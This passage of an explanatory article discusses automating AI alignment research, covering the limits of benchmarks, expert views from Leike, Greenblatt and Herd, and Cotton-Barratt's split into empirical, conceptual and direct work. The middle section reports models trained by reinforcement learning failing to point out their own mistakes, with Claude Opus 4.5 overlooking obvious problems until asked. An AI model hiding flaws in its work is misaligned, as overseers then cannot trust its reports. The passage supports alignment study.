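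The reply holds for known faults with good tests, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. A new or very rare fault may have no benchmark, so they suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation will have. They also say that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make tests so slow that safety research could fall behind the development of more capable models.

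Leike remains optimistic about building an automated researcher that people can trust. But according to Transformer, he concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also interviewed by Transformer, says that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out their own mistakes, since this would lower their reward. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 have seen it overlook obvious problems and then identify them at once when asked directly. This is a reason to keep the agent that does the work separate from the helper that looks for flaws, as RRM does. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute thinks that good behaviour in a chatbot is very weak evidence of how a more capable system will behave when it works independently.

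### Three kinds of alignment work

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, suggests that people should stop treating alignment research as one job to automate. His categories differ from Carlsmith's because they concern the purpose of the work:

| Kind of work | What it involves | Outlook for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Designing and running experiments | Likely to come anyway, since it needs nearly the same skills as capabilities research |
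| Conceptual | Working out what to aim for and how to measure it | Harder, because progress has no clear signal |
| Direct | Making a particular AI system more aligned | Possible through AI feedback, monitoring and careful review of training data |

Cotton-Barratt counts the design of benchmarks as conceptual work. By this definition, Anthropic's agents automated empirical work, while people still did the conceptual work. Sonnet 5's attempt to improve Opus 4.8 was closer to direct work. The helper's work in RRM is too, because the helper supervises a particular system during training.

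He sees little need to speed up the automation of experiments, since general progress in AI will bring it about. He thinks it would be more useful to work on what the experiments need, especially better measures of alignment, and more valuable still to automate conceptual research. If AI could do conceptual research well, he thinks the alignment problem would be more or less solved, because the same systems could work out how to automate the rest safely.

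However, developers might know how to train a well-aligned system before they can measure how aligned it is. Choosing whatever scored highest on the available benchmarks could then give worse results than following their best judgement about training. Anthropic's agents could not choose judgement over the score, because their task was to raise the score.

Direct work might make individual systems safe even without good measures, but Cotton-Barratt thinks people would find it hard to be very confident of this. With every new generation, they would have to ask whether the old techniques still worked. He therefore sees empirical and direct work mainly as ways to avoid catastrophe until AI can do the conceptual work.
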